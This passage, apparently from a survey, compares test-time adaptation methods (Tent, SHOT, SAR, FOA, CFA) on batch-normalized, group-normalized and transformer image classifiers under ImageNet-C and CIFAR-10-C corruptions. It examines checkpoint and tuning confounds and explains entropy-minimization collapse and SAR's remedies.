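To see whether networks without BN can gain from adaptation, we need methods that run on all of them. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) provides the broadest comparison. Its benchmark, TTAB, puts 11 methods into one code library with shared data and a common optimizer, because earlier papers had used different checkpoints, learning rates and rules for resetting the model. It uses corruption severity 5 throughout. The main results are for BN networks, and an appendix repeats the corruption experiments with GN and LN.

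These are the errors on ImageNet-C, with online adaptation for SHOT, Tent and SAR:

| | BN ResNet-50 | GN ResNet-50 | ViT-Base (LN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 82.4% | 70.4% | 66.9% |
| BN statistics adaptation | 72.3% | – | – |
| SHOT | 62.4% | 63.1% | 47.6% |
| Tent | 61.9% | 76.8% | 43.3% |
| SAR | 59.1% | 58.0% | 37.8% |
| **Points gained with SAR** | 23.3 | 12.4 | 29.1 |
| **Relative error reduction with SAR** | 28% | 18% | 43% |

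With SAR, the two ResNet-50s finish about one point apart. The BN network gains almost twice as much because it starts 12 points lower.

Most of this extra gain seems to come from replacing the stored statistics. Recomputing them lowers the BN network's error from 82.4% to 72.3%, close to where the GN network starts. SAR's final error on the BN network is another 13.2 points lower, while its total gain on the GN network is 12.4 points. SAR's learned updates therefore appear to help about equally with either kind of normalization, and the BN network gains roughly ten more points from recomputing statistics, which the GN network can't do. The match is looser for SHOT, which ends 9.9 points below the BN network's error with recomputed statistics and gains 7.3 points on the GN network.

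Tent doesn't fit this pattern. It lowers the BN network's error by 20.5 points but raises the GN network's by 6.4, because entropy minimization can make a GN model collapse under severe corruption. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023), which introduced SAR, also reports that Tent helped a BN ResNet-50 but hurt a GN one under severe Gaussian noise with evenly mixed classes. Tent was stable on the GN network at severity 3.

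SAR reduces this problem on the GN ResNet-50 but doesn't remove it. The average gain of 12.4 points includes three corruptions on which SAR increased the error: defocus blur, glass blur and elastic distortion. The error rose most on elastic distortion, from 83.9% to 94.0%. On the other 12 corruptions, the average error fell from 66.5% to 50.0%, a gain of 16.5 points. Switching SAR off for the three corruptions where it increased the error would raise the overall gain only to 13.2 points, so these failures explain little of why the GN network gains less than the BN one.

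The transformer gains more than either ResNet, and SAR improves it on all 15 corruptions. On snow, its error falls from 84.2% to 33.2%. Its gain can't be explained by outdated statistics, because it stores none, or by a poor starting accuracy, because it starts with the lowest average error of the three networks. This is the strongest evidence in TTAB that large gains don't require BN.

The BN network gets its gain sooner. In TTAB's episodic tests, where no updates carry over between batches, Tent gains 12.1 points on the BN ResNet-50, and new statistics alone provide 10.1 of them. It gains only 0.5 points on the GN ResNet-50 and 0.8 on the transformer. On these two networks, Tent's small parameter updates have to accumulate over many batches before they make much difference, and this accumulation can also make the network collapse.

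A larger update can work within one batch. SHOT updates the whole feature extractor, and in the episodic tests it lowers the transformer's error by 19.9 points, to 47.0%, slightly better than its online result. The episodic gain on the GN ResNet-50 is 5.0 points. So a network without BN can adapt quickly, but in these results only the transformer improves by a large amount.

### The same comparison on small images

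On CIFAR-10-C, Zhao and colleagues used a ResNet-26, a shallower network, and a smaller transformer called ViT-Small. SHOT is the more useful method for comparing these backbones, because SAR does poorly on the GN network:

| | BN ResNet-26 | GN ResNet-26 | ViT-Small (LN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 44.3% | 30.9% | 14.2% |
| BN statistics adaptation | 27.5% | – | – |
| SHOT | 21.0% | 20.8% | 7.4% |
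| Tent | 21.7% | 36.8% | 8.1% |
| SAR | 21.9% | 29.4% | 8.7% |
| **Points gained with SHOT** | 23.3 | 10.1 | 6.8 |
| **Relative error reduction with SHOT** | 53% | 33% | 48% |

The two ResNets again have almost the same final error with SHOT. Test-time training gives nearly the same result, with final errors of 20.0% and 20.2%, but it needs an extra training task that strict test-time adaptation does not allow.

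The transformer gains the fewest points, less than a third as many as the BN ResNet, but SHOT removes nearly half of its errors. Its baseline error is 14.2%, so it could not have gained 23 points. On ImageNet-C, the transformer leads in both points gained and share of errors removed, so the choice of measure doesn't explain its advantage there.

SAR brings the GN network's error level with the BN network's on ImageNet-C but not on CIFAR-10-C, where it lowers the GN network's error by only 1.5 points. On Gaussian noise, SAR raises the GN network's error from 56.1% to 65.5%. SHOT brings the two networks level on both benchmarks. GN and BN networks can therefore reach similar error after adaptation, but they don't always, and BN networks reach it with a wider range of methods.

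### How fair are these comparisons?

The ImageNet-C results conflict between studies, a problem the CIFAR-10-C comparison mostly avoids. In TTAB, the unadapted GN ResNet-50 does slightly better than the BN one with new statistics, at 70.4% error against 72.3%. In Schneider and colleagues' experiments, the unadapted GN network did far worse than the adapted BN network. Averaging over all severities instead of using only the worst may explain some of this difference, and differences in training are another likely cause.

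Most researchers download their ImageNet checkpoints. *Bag of Tricks* (Mounsaveng, 2024) uses a BN ResNet-50 from torchvision, and a GN ResNet-50 and ViT-Base from timm, another library of pretrained vision models. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* also uses weights from these two libraries, and its baseline accuracies are 18.0% for the BN ResNet-50, 30.6% for the GN ResNet-50 and 29.9% for ViT-Base. The corresponding accuracies in TTAB are 17.6%, 29.6% and 33.1%, which suggests that at least the ResNets have similar origins.

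The GN network in timm, Hugging Face's *resnet50_gn.a1h_in1k*, was trained with a newer recipe than the torchvision BN network. PromptLayer's third-party description of the checkpoint lists the recipe as A1, from the ResNet training paper *ResNet Strikes Back*, and the clean accuracy as 81.2%, about five points above the torchvision network's 76.1%. If TTAB used this checkpoint, some of the GN network's 12-point head start on corrupted images comes from better training rather than normalization.

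The difference in clean accuracy also affects the share of the gap closed. Given those accuracies, SAR closes about 40% of the gap for the BN ResNet-50 and 24% for the GN one. If we instead measure from the BN network's error with new statistics, SAR closes about 27% of the remaining gap. By this measure too, learning helps the two networks by similar amounts once the stored statistics are replaced.

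A better-matched test would use a BN ResNet-50 trained with a recipe similar to the GN network's. Hugging Face's *Model card for resnet50.a1_in1k* describes such a network, trained with A1. Adapting both networks would help separate the effect of normalization from that of training. It would also show how much of the usual ResNet-50's weakness comes from its older training recipe. This matters for interpreting the published gains, because adaptation might help a BN network less if it starts out stronger.

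Zhao and colleagues released a CIFAR-10 pretraining script in which the BN and GN versions of the ResNet-26 differ only in a normalization setting. Both versions also learn to recognize rotations, which test-time training requires. The script is an improved version of the one they used for the paper, so the paper's two networks may not match exactly, but they match much more closely than the ImageNet ones. The GN network is still 13.4 points ahead before adaptation, and the two are still level after adaptation with SHOT. The main ResNet finding therefore doesn't depend on the mismatched ImageNet checkpoints.

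Better training doesn't necessarily shrink the gains, either. Zhao and colleagues saved ResNet-26 checkpoints at many stages of training and adapted each one. Networks that were more accurate on corrupted images before adaptation were also more accurate afterwards, and SHOT could harm the weakest ones. They concluded that adaptation works better on better models. The correlation is weak support for that, because final accuracy includes baseline accuracy, so a method that did nothing would produce a perfect correlation. The same study found that gains from adaptation are smaller after some kinds of training augmentation.

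TTAB's main results rely on test labels for tuning, a procedure called oracle model selection. The adaptation method takes up to 50 update steps on each batch, or 25 on the larger datasets. After each step, the benchmark checks the predictions against the true labels, and it keeps the version of the model that scores best. For online adaptation, Zhao and colleagues also searched for the best combination of learning rate and number of steps. They wanted to estimate how well each method could do under ideal tuning, which is impossible in a real deployment because the labels would not be available.

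The GN and transformer results may not have had this advantage. Zhao and colleagues write that the settings for their appendix results, which include GN and LN, follow "commonly accepted practices." The BN column in the two tables above would then come from label-based tuning and the other two columns from ordinary settings, which would tend to favor BN. With equal tuning, the GN ResNet-50 might have been further ahead with SAR, and Tent might have done less damage to it.

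Using the labels may not have raised the BN network's score much, however. When Zhao and colleagues tested SHOT, choosing the best model for each batch helped at first, but the model soon overfit individual batches and did worse on later ones. So TTAB's online figures may not be an upper limit, and small differences between its columns mean little, including the one-point difference between the two ResNet-50s with SAR.

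The transformer's lead is too large to dismiss in this way, but it isn't evidence about layer normalization in particular, because ViT-Base differs from a ResNet-50 in many other ways. It uses attention in place of most convolutions and has more than three times as many parameters. Many ViT-Base checkpoints were also trained on far larger image collections than the standard ResNet-50 was. A fair test of LN would change only the normalization and keep the architecture and training the same, as in the GN experiments.

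Clean accuracy doesn't explain the lead. For any clean error between 15% and 25%, a range that covers most ViT-Base checkpoints, SAR's 29.1-point gain closes 56% to 69% of the gap between corrupted and clean accuracy, a larger share than for either ResNet. But the size of the gain may depend on the checkpoint. TTAB's ViT-Base is 33.1% accurate on corrupted images before adaptation, and another checkpoint with the same architecture and normalization could start much higher and have less accuracy to recover.

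## How far do vision transformer results depend on the checkpoint?

Many checkpoints share the ViT-Base architecture, and their published baseline accuracies on ImageNet-C at severity 5 range from about 30% to 56%. Adaptation usually adds more points to a network that starts lower, so the same method can gain 28 points on one ViT-Base checkpoint and 5 on another. Adaptation recovers a more consistent share of the accuracy lost to corruption, at least for methods that pull the network's internal features back toward their values on clean images.

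### One weights file, two baselines

In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, the unadapted ViT-Base is 29.9% accurate, slightly worse than the group-normalized (GN) ResNet-50. A year later, *Test-Time Model Adaptation with Only Forward Passes* (Niu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) reported 55.5% for a ViT-Base on the same benchmark at the same severity. Both papers have the same first author, Shuaicheng Niu, and cite the same weights file. The file belongs to AugReg, a set of transformers trained with extra data augmentation and regularization. According to its file name, the network was trained first on ImageNet-21k, a collection of about 14 million images, and then on ordinary ImageNet.

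If the weights are the same, the likeliest cause is input normalization. This step comes before the network and has nothing to do with its normalization layers. It subtracts a fixed number from each color channel and divides by another. For pixel values $x$ between 0 and 1, many vision transformers expect the first of these formulas, while ResNets expect the second (shown for the red channel):

$$z=\frac{x-0.5}{0.5}\qquad\qquad z'=\frac{x-0.485}{0.229}\approx2.18\,z+0.07$$

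If a transformer receives $z'$ instead of $z$, every input image has more than twice the contrast used in training. Code written for ResNets would cause this mismatch without raising an error.

The results on individual corruptions fit this explanation well. The ViT-Base with the low baseline scores 9.4% against 56.8% on Gaussian noise and 15.8% against 62.2% on snow. It does better on only one of the 15 corruptions, reduced contrast, where it scores 43.9% against 32.6%. Extra contrast in the input would partly cancel that corruption and make most others worse. But neither paper lists its input normalization among the implementation details, so the cause is unconfirmed.

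A third result also points to a problem with the low baseline. In *Robustifying Vision Transformer without Retraining from Scratch by Test-Time Class-Conditional Feature Alignment*, Kojima, Matsuo and Iwasawa (2022) tested an AugReg ViT-Base with the 0.5 values and measured 51.0% before adaptation, much closer to 55.5% than to 29.9%. Clean accuracy also differs slightly, at 84.4% for Kojima and colleagues and 85.2% for Niu and colleagues, so the two studies may not have loaded identical weights.

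Kojima and colleagues also used an older ViT-Base, which had 38.1% accuracy before adaptation. It is easy to confuse with the AugReg network because the timm library supplied both under the name *vit_base_patch16_224*, the older one in version 0.4.9 and the AugReg one in version 0.5.0. In their survey of online adaptation, Wang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind Tent) appear to have used the older network, which had 36.8% accuracy before adaptation.

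| Study and test stream | Weights | Input normalization | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, images in class order | AugReg | not given | 29.9% | 58.0% (SAR) | 28.1 |
| Niu and colleagues, images in class order | AugReg, same file | not given | 55.5% | 60.8% (SAR) | 5.3 |
| Niu and colleagues, shuffled images | AugReg, same file | not given | 55.5% | 62.7% (SAR) | 7.2 |
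| Kojima and colleagues, shuffled images | AugReg | 0.5 | 51.0% | 62.4% (CFA) | 11.4 |
| Kojima and colleagues, shuffled images | older | 0.5 | 38.1% | 56.1% (CFA) | 18.0 |
| Wang and colleagues, batches of 16 | older | 0.5 | 36.8% | 47.3% (SAR) | 10.5 |

The first two rows are the closest comparison because they share a method, its main settings, a cited weights file and a type of test stream. Their baselines differ by 25.6 points, but their adapted accuracies differ by only 2.8. If input normalization caused the baseline gap, most of SAR's 28-point gain came from correcting an error that could have been avoided by setting two constants correctly.

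The large transformer gain in the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues also reflects a low starting accuracy. Their ViT-Base went from 33.1% to 62.2% with SAR, while Niu and colleagues reached almost the same final accuracy from 55.5%. Adaptation did produce this large gain without batch normalization (BN), but 29 points isn't typical of a ViT-Base that works properly before adaptation.

### What methods add to the stronger ViT-Base

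The 55.5% baseline isn't peculiar to one study. The ViT-B/16 in *Tempora* has the same baseline, and Tent's 4.5-point gain there is close to the 4.1 points that Niu and colleagues found. Their paper compares a range of methods on this network, whose clean accuracy is 85.2%:

| Method | Accuracy at severity 5 | Points gained | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 55.5% | – | – |
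| Shift the final features only | 59.1% | 3.6 | 12% |
| Tent | 59.6% | 4.1 | 14% |
| CoTTA | 61.7% | 6.2 | 21% |
| SAR | 62.7% | 7.2 | 24% |
| FOA | 66.3% | 10.8 | 36% |
| FOA's objective, applied to layer normalization by gradient descent | 70.5% | 15.0 | 51% |

Tent's average gain is small largely because of fog, where its accuracy fell from 65.7% to 2.3%. It gained 8.9 points on average over the other 14 corruptions, and the drop on fog cancelled more than half of that benefit.

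Niu and colleagues' own method, Forward-Optimization Adaptation (FOA), leaves the weights unchanged and adds three extra vectors, called prompts, alongside the tokens that represent the image. For each batch, a search algorithm tries 28 versions of the prompts. It scores each version on the entropy of the predictions, which Tent also uses, and on how far the network's features have moved from their values on clean images. To measure this shift, FOA compares the mean and standard deviation of the class token, an extra token that the classifier reads to make its prediction, with stored values at every layer. FOA keeps the predictions from the best version and uses the scores to guide its next search.

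The feature-mismatch part of the score matters most. Searching for prompts by entropy alone lowered accuracy to 44.9%, while searching by feature mismatch alone raised it to 63.4%. The same holds without prompts. The method in the last row of the table updates the scales and shifts of the layer normalization (LN) layers by gradient descent, as Tent does, but it uses FOA's objective and gains 15.0 points, compared with Tent's 4.1. So Tent's small gain reflects the limits of entropy minimization more than how much this transformer can improve.

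*Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) reaches the related conclusion, from theory, that even images the network classifies very confidently can harm adaptation if the confidence comes from something other than the object's shape. Its method, DeYO, therefore combines entropy with a measure of how much the shape influences the prediction.

Shifting the final features is the method here most similar to BN statistics adaptation. Just before the classifier, it moves the average class token on corrupted images back to its average on clean ones, which requires no learning and almost no extra computing time. This closes 12% of the gap, while replacing the BN statistics closed about 17% for Zhao and colleagues' ResNet-50 at the same severity, assuming that network has the usual clean accuracy. A transformer stores no such statistics, but it can still gain from a simple correction.

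Unlike Tent, FOA needs stored statistics from clean images. Niu and colleagues computed these from the ImageNet validation set, which contains the uncorrupted originals of the ImageNet-C test images, so the results could be slightly inflated. However, in a test on Gaussian noise, accuracy was already stable with statistics from 32 images, so the method doesn't depend on using every original.

Niu and colleagues also compared three kinds of backbone on Gaussian noise. Tent raised the accuracy of a BN ResNet-50 from 3.0% to 29.4%, VisionMamba (an image network that doesn't use attention) from 40.9% to 49.2%, and the ViT-Base from 56.8% to 60.3%. It removed 27%, 14% and 8% of their errors, respectively, so its benefit is smaller for the stronger networks by this measure too. With FOA's better objective, gradient descent removed 32% of the ResNet's errors and 26% of VisionMamba's, so the stronger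 network got most of the relative benefit that the weaker one did.

### One alignment method on twelve backbones

Kojima and colleagues had already used feature alignment on a much wider range of backbones. Their method, class-conditional feature alignment (CFA), works on the feature vector $f(x)$ that a network passes to its final classifier. Before deployment, it squashes the features of the training images into a fixed range:

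$$h(x)=\tanh\!\big(\mathrm{LN}^{\dagger}(f(x))\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{LN}^{\dagger}$ is layer normalization without a learned scale or shift. The method then stores the overall mean $\mu^s$ of these features, their higher moments $M_k^s$ (which describe each feature's spread and skew), and the mean $\mu_c^s$ for each class $c$.

During deployment, the network predicts a class for every image in a batch. CFA computes the same quantities for the batch, marked $t$, using the predicted classes in place of labels. It then takes a gradient step to reduce the mismatch:

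$$\mathcal{L}=\frac12\lVert\mu^s-\mu^t\rVert+\sum_{k=2}^{3}\frac{1}{2^k}\lVert M_k^s-M_k^t\rVert+\frac{1}{2|C'|}\sum_{c\in C'}\lVert\mu_c^s-\mu_c^t\rVert$$

$C'$ is the set of classes predicted in the batch. The update affects the next batch, because the model has already output its predictions for the current one.

The class means help because a corruption can shift them without shifting the overall mean. Suppose one squashed feature, which lies between −1 and 1, averages −0.8 for cats and +0.8 for dogs, and a corruption pulls these averages in to −0.2 and +0.2. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, the overall mean is still 0, so the first term doesn't detect the change. The last term does, because each class mean is now 0.6 away from its training value. The second term would also detect the smaller spread. On ImageNet there are 1,000 classes and only 64 images in a batch, so a class mean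 will often come from a single image. In practice, CFA pulls each image toward the training average of the class that the network has guessed.

On the older ViT-Base, aligning the overall distribution cut the error from 61.9% to 46.7%, aligning the class means cut it to 45.3%, and doing both cut it to 43.9%. CFA needs statistics from the training data, which Tent's strict setting doesn't allow. Kojima and colleagues argue that a model's owner could publish these statistics without publishing any images, much as BN layers already store statistics.

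They ran CFA with the same settings on 12 public checkpoints. Besides ordinary and AugReg transformers, the set includes DeiT, which was trained partly to imitate another network; BEiT, which used self-supervised pretraining; and MLP-Mixer, which replaces attention with simpler layers. The ResNets use BN, and the other models use LN. The table lists error rates at severity 5, from the weakest baseline to the strongest, and the last two columns are calculated from these rates.

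| Backbone | Clean error | Before | After CFA | Points gained | Relative error reduction | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 24.8% | 82.0% | 58.8% | 23.2 | 28% | 41% |
| ResNet-101 | 23.4% | 77.4% | 55.3% | 22.1 | 29% | 41% |
| MLP-Mixer-L | 28.2% | 77.1% | 56.3% | 20.8 | 27% | 43% |
| MLP-Mixer-B | 23.5% | 73.3% | 52.4% | 20.9 | 29% | 42% |
| ViT-Base, older | 18.6% | 61.9% | 43.9% | 18.0 | 29% | 42% |
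| DeiT-S | 19.0% | 59.9% | 46.0% | 13.9 | 23% | 34% |
| ViT-Large, older | 17.1% | 53.4% | 40.2% | 13.2 | 25% | 36% |
| DeiT-B | 16.8% | 52.9% | 39.9% | 13.0 | 25% | 36% |
| ViT-Base, AugReg | 15.6% | 49.0% | 37.6% | 11.4 | 23% | 34% |
| BEiT-B | 15.0% | 48.3% | 35.4% | 12.9 | 27% | 39% |
| ViT-Large, AugReg | 14.3% | 39.1% | 32.1% | 7.0 | 18% | 28% |
| BEiT-L | 12.7% | 35.9% | 26.0% | 9.9 | 28% | 43% |

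The gain in accuracy points falls steadily as the baseline improves, from 23.2 for the ResNet-50 to 9.9 for BEiT-L and 7.0 for the AugReg ViT-Large. The share of the gap closed does not fall steadily. BEiT-L starts with less than half the ResNet-50's error but recovers a slightly larger share of the accuracy it lost. The two AugReg networks are at or near the bottom by this measure, which could mean that their training had already fixed some of the problems that CFA corrects.

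The MLP-Mixers are the most useful comparison for normalization because they use LN and so have no outdated statistics. Even so, they perform nearly as badly as the ResNets before adaptation and gain nearly as many points from it. Here a large gain in points is more closely associated with a weak baseline than with BN.

CFA uses training statistics, which could give it an unfair advantage. Kojima and colleagues also ran a version of SHOT called SHOT-IM, which needs no such statistics. It closes 40% to 41% of the gap for the ResNets and 23% to 37% for the other ten backbones. So the ResNets have some advantage with this method, but it's much smaller than it appears when measured in points.

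The gains in the table come from updating only the normalization layers, and larger gains are possible. When CFA updated the whole feature extractor, the older ViT-Base's error fell further, from 43.9% to 41.8%, and the older ViT-Large's from 40.2% to 36.6%. But updating the whole feature extractor with Tent raised the older ViT-Base's error from 50.6% to 56.2%.

Kojima and colleagues' headline result is an error of 19.8% for BEiT-L with CFA, averaged over all five severities, compared with the earlier record of 44.0% for Tent on a ResNet-50. But BEiT-L has an error of only 24.5% without adaptation, so the change of backbone accounts for 19.5 of the 24.2 points between the two results, and CFA for 4.7. CFA still lowered the error at every severity, from 1.5 points at level 1 to 9.9 at level 5, and closed about 40% of the gap overall. Tent lowered the average error of the same BEiT-L only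 to 22.1%.

### Eight methods on the older ViT-Base

The survey by Wang and colleagues is less encouraging. They moved eight online methods to the older ViT-Base, replacing updates to BN layers with updates to LN layers and dropping any part that a transformer couldn't run. Besides Tent, SAR and MEMO, the methods were:

- CoTTA, which learns from a running average of its own past weights
- Conj-CE, which works like Tent but predicts each batch again after updating on it
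- RoTTA, which keeps a class-balanced memory of recent images
- TAST, which trains small added modules using each image's nearest neighbors
- ROID, which gives more weight to confident and varied predictions and averages the adapted weights with earlier ones

These are the error rates at severity 5 with batches of 16 images and of one:

| Method | ImageNet-C, batch of 16 | ImageNet-C, batch of 1 | CIFAR-10-C, batch of 16 | CIFAR-10-C, batch of 1 |
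|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 63.2% | 63.2% | 23.9% | 23.9% |
| Tent | 77.7% | 98.2% | 24.9% | 52.3% |
| CoTTA | 72.4% | 73.9% | 24.7% | 24.7% |
| SAR | 52.7% | 67.5% | 23.7% | 23.9% |
| Conj-CE | 61.0% | 97.3% | 26.1% | 42.1% |
| MEMO | 90.3% | 99.3% | 21.2% | 27.7% |
| RoTTA | 62.8% | 62.8% | 23.4% | 23.5% |
| TAST | 69.8% | 69.9% | 44.9% | 45.2% |
| ROID | 46.7% | 99.9% | 13.4% | 90.0% |

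On ImageNet-C with batches of 16, only four of the eight methods were more accurate than the unadapted network, and RoTTA was only slightly so. With one image at a time, RoTTA was the only method that didn't reduce accuracy, and ROID went from the best result to almost no correct predictions.

This sensitivity to batch size needs a different explanation from the one for BN networks, because LN computes its statistics from each image separately and a small batch can't distort them. Batch size instead affects how the network learns. With one image per batch, it takes 16 times as many steps as with batches of 16, and each step depends on the prediction for a single image. Wang and colleagues describe one standard learning rate and don't mention reducing it for the smaller batch. In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, Tent used a learning rate 64 times smaller for single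 images and still raised the ViT-Base's accuracy from 29.9% to 47.7%. Wang and colleagues found that increasing the batch size beyond 16 images made little further difference on CIFAR-10-C.

The learning rate matters with larger batches too. At the survey's default setting, Tent raised the ImageNet-C error from 63.2% to 77.7%. With a learning rate ten times lower, it reduced the error to 55.1%. Kojima and colleagues also reduced the error with Tent, from 61.9% to 50.6%, on what seems to be the same checkpoint. They used batches of 64, a different optimizer and a cap on the size of each update. Tent's poor result in the survey is therefore mostly due to the settings, although a method that needs such careful tuning is hard to use without labels.

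SAR's results are more consistent across checkpoints. If the survey's network has the clean error of 18.6% that Kojima and colleagues measured, SAR closed about 24% of the gap, the same share as on Niu and colleagues' much stronger ViT-Base and on Zhao and colleagues' GN ResNet-50. On the BN ResNet-50, it closed about 40%. The batch sizes and tuning differ, so the close agreement is partly luck, but it suggests that Zhao and colleagues' ViT-Base, where SAR closed more than half the gap, is unusual.

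The CIFAR-10-C baselines show that a checkpoint can matter even when researchers do the final training themselves. Two groups fine-tuned a ViT-Base on CIFAR-10. Kojima and colleagues' model had an error of 14.6% at severity 5, which CFA reduced to 8.4%. Wang and colleagues' model started at 23.9%. The training schedules differed, but neither study tested whether that caused the gap.

Changing to another transformer can remove a gain. Wang and colleagues repeated the ImageNet-C test with Swin, a transformer that computes attention within small windows of the image. Its error before adaptation was 54.6%, already lower than most methods achieved on the ViT-Base. SAR, which had cut the ViT-Base's error by 10.5 points, raised Swin's to 55.4%. The survey reports that ROID cut Swin's error to 31.75%, but it gives the same figure for ROID on CIFAR-100-C with the ViT-Base, so this may be a copying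 mistake.

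## When does adaptation make models without batch normalization worse?

Tent can make a GN or LN network worse when the corruption is severe, especially if it keeps updating the network for a long time without a reset. These networks don't use batch statistics, so the harm comes from entropy minimization itself, which can make them collapse. A strong baseline doesn't cause or prevent this failure.

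### Three harder test streams

*Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* compared a BN ResNet-50, a GN ResNet-50 and a ViT-Base with LN. It removed three conveniences of the usual ImageNet-C test, one at a time:

- **Mixed corruptions:** all 15 corruptions arrive shuffled together, in one stream of 750,000 images.
- **Small batches:** in the extreme case, the network adapts to one image at a time.
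- **Ordered classes:** all the images of one class arrive before those of the next.

*Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an extension by largely the same team, added results for GN and LN on the usual stream. The table combines results from both papers, showing accuracy with Tent at severity 5.

| Test stream | BN ResNet-50 | GN ResNet-50 | ViT-Base (LN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 30.6% | 29.9% |
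| Usual stream | 42.6% | 25.1% | 47.9% |
| Ordered classes | 2.1% | 22.0% | 47.3% |
| One image at a time | 0.1% | 21.5% | 47.7% |
| Mixed corruptions | 2.3% | 13.4% | 16.5% |

The BN network gains a lot on the usual stream but fails on the other three. The GN network gets worse on all four. The transformer gains about 18 points except when the corruptions are mixed, but these gains may be inflated, since a later paper reports 55.5% for the same weights before adaptation.

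All three hard streams make BN's statistics unreliable, because these need a reasonably large batch with one corruption and a normal mix of classes. Larger batches help only partly. With mixed corruptions, raising the batch size from 64 to 1,024 lifted Tent's accuracy on the BN network from 2.3% to 16.4%, still below the network's 18.0% without adaptation.

GN and LN avoid this problem, but Tent still learns from the network's own predictions, and its updates still affect every later image.

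The GN network can learn from the same images if the objective is different. On Gaussian noise at severity 5, it is 18.0% accurate before adaptation. Tent, adapting to one image at a time, lowers this to 2.5%, while test-time training, with its rotation task, raises it to 40.9%. Test-time training had extra help, because the researchers first trained a rotation-predicting branch on ImageNet. On the transformer, the results of test-time training varied widely with the order of the images.

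### How a network collapses

The researchers behind *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* followed Tent on the GN ResNet-50 as it adapted to shuffled images with Gaussian noise. At severity 5, the network began to collapse after about 120 batches, or 7,700 images. The failure runs as follows:

1. The noise causes many wrong predictions. Tent has no labels, so it makes these more confident along with the correct ones.
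2. The gradient, which sets the size and direction of each update, suddenly grows.
3. The network assigns more and more images to one class, whatever they show.
4. The gradient shrinks almost to zero, because the predictions are now nearly certain. Tent then has no reason to change them, and the network stays collapsed.

At severity 3, the gradient stayed within a steady range and the network kept working.

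A toy example with two classes, A and B, shows how this can happen. Let $z$ be the network's score for an image, positive if it favors A and negative if it favors B. The probability of A is $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$, and a step that lowers the entropy pushes the score by an amount proportional to

$$-\frac{dH}{dz}=p(1-p)\,z$$

The push always has the same sign as $z$ and doesn't depend on the true label, so it strengthens whichever class the network already predicts, even when that class is wrong.

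Suppose two images of A have scores of 1 and two images of B have scores of −1. A corruption adds 0.5 to every score, which gives 1.5 and −0.5, so all four predictions are still correct. Tent can change only one parameter, $b$, which the model adds to every score.

| $b$ | Score of each A image | Score of each B image | Total push on $b$ | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.21 | 4 of 4 |
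| 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 2 of 4 |
| 1.7 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.67 | 2 of 4 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 0.05 | 2 of 4 |

At first the A images push $b$ up harder than the B images push it down. Once $b$ passes 0.5, the network labels the B images as A too, and all four push the same way. The total push triples, then fades as the predictions approach certainty. A real network has thousands of adjustable scales and shifts, and the researchers attribute its gradient spike to particular noisy images with very large gradients. The toy example suggests another possible cause, that the images stop pushing in opposite directions.

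The collapse in the toy starts from a small tilt toward A. Niu and colleagues measure this kind of tilt in real networks and call it inequity. They average the features of all the images in a batch, pass the average to the classifier, and calculate

$$I=\ln C+\sum_{c=1}^{C}p'_c\ln p'_c$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $p'_c$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $c$. If the network treats the classes evenly, the averaged features should leave the classifier undecided, and $I$ is zero. With 1,000 classes, $I$ rises to about 6.9 if the classifier is certain.

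Inequity was higher for more severe noise even before adaptation. Once Tent started, it grew faster and faster at severity 5 but stayed low at severity 3. Networks usually collapsed to the class they had favored at the start. On foggy images, for example, the GN network favored class 974 ("geyser" in the standard ImageNet numbering) and later predicted it for everything. This pattern didn't hold for impulse noise on the GN network or snow on the transformer.

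To test whether the poor starting state causes the collapse, Niu and colleagues repaired it before running Tent, using a few update steps that reduced inequity and redundancy. Redundancy is high when different features carry the same information. On Gaussian noise with ordered classes, Tent alone left the GN network with 2.6% accuracy. With two repair steps before Tent, accuracy was 5.1%, with four it was 16.3%, and with six it was 33.5%, well above the unadapted network's 17.9%. This is good evidence that the starting state matters, since Tent was unchanged.

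### SAR's three remedies

SAR keeps Tent's objective but tries to limit the damage from bad updates. The name stands for sharpness-aware and reliable entropy minimization.

**An entropy filter.** SAR learns from an image $x$ only if the entropy of its prediction, $E(x;\Theta)$, is low enough:

$$E(x;\Theta)<E_0=0.4\ln 1000\approx 2.76$$

Here $\Theta$ stands for the network's parameters. A prediction spread evenly over several classes passes the filter only if there are at most 15 of them. The filter removes many of the images with large gradients. Filtering by gradient size would be more direct, but no single threshold would suit all networks and corruptions, because typical gradient sizes differ between them. On Gaussian noise at severity 5, about a quarter of the images passed the filter on the GN network.

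**A flat minimum.** Some confident images still produce large gradients. SAR therefore looks for parameters where a small change in any direction leaves the entropy low:

$$\min_{\Theta}\;\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho}E(x;\Theta+\epsilon),\qquad \rho=0.05$$

Solving the inner problem exactly would take too long, so SAR approximates it with one step in the direction that raises entropy fastest:

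$$\hat\epsilon=\rho\,\frac{\nabla E(x;\Theta)}{\lVert\nabla E(x;\Theta)\rVert}$$

It computes the gradient at $\Theta+\hat\epsilon$ and uses that gradient to update $\Theta$. A later bad update should then do less harm, because nearby parameter values also work reasonably well.

**A reset rule.** SAR keeps a running average of the entropy, $e_m$, which it updates as

$$e_m\leftarrow 0.9\,e_m+0.1\,E(x;\Theta+\hat\epsilon)$$

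If $e_m$ falls below 0.2, SAR restores the original parameters. A collapsed network predicts a class for every image with near certainty, so very low entropy suggests collapse.

These are the accuracies with mixed corruptions:

| Backbone and severity | No adaptation | Tent | EATA | SAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BN ResNet-50, severity 5 | 18.0% | 2.3% | 26.8% | – |
| GN ResNet-50, severity 5 | 30.6% | 13.4% | 38.1% | 38.3% |
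| ViT-Base, severity 5 | 29.9% | 16.5% | 55.7% | 57.1% |
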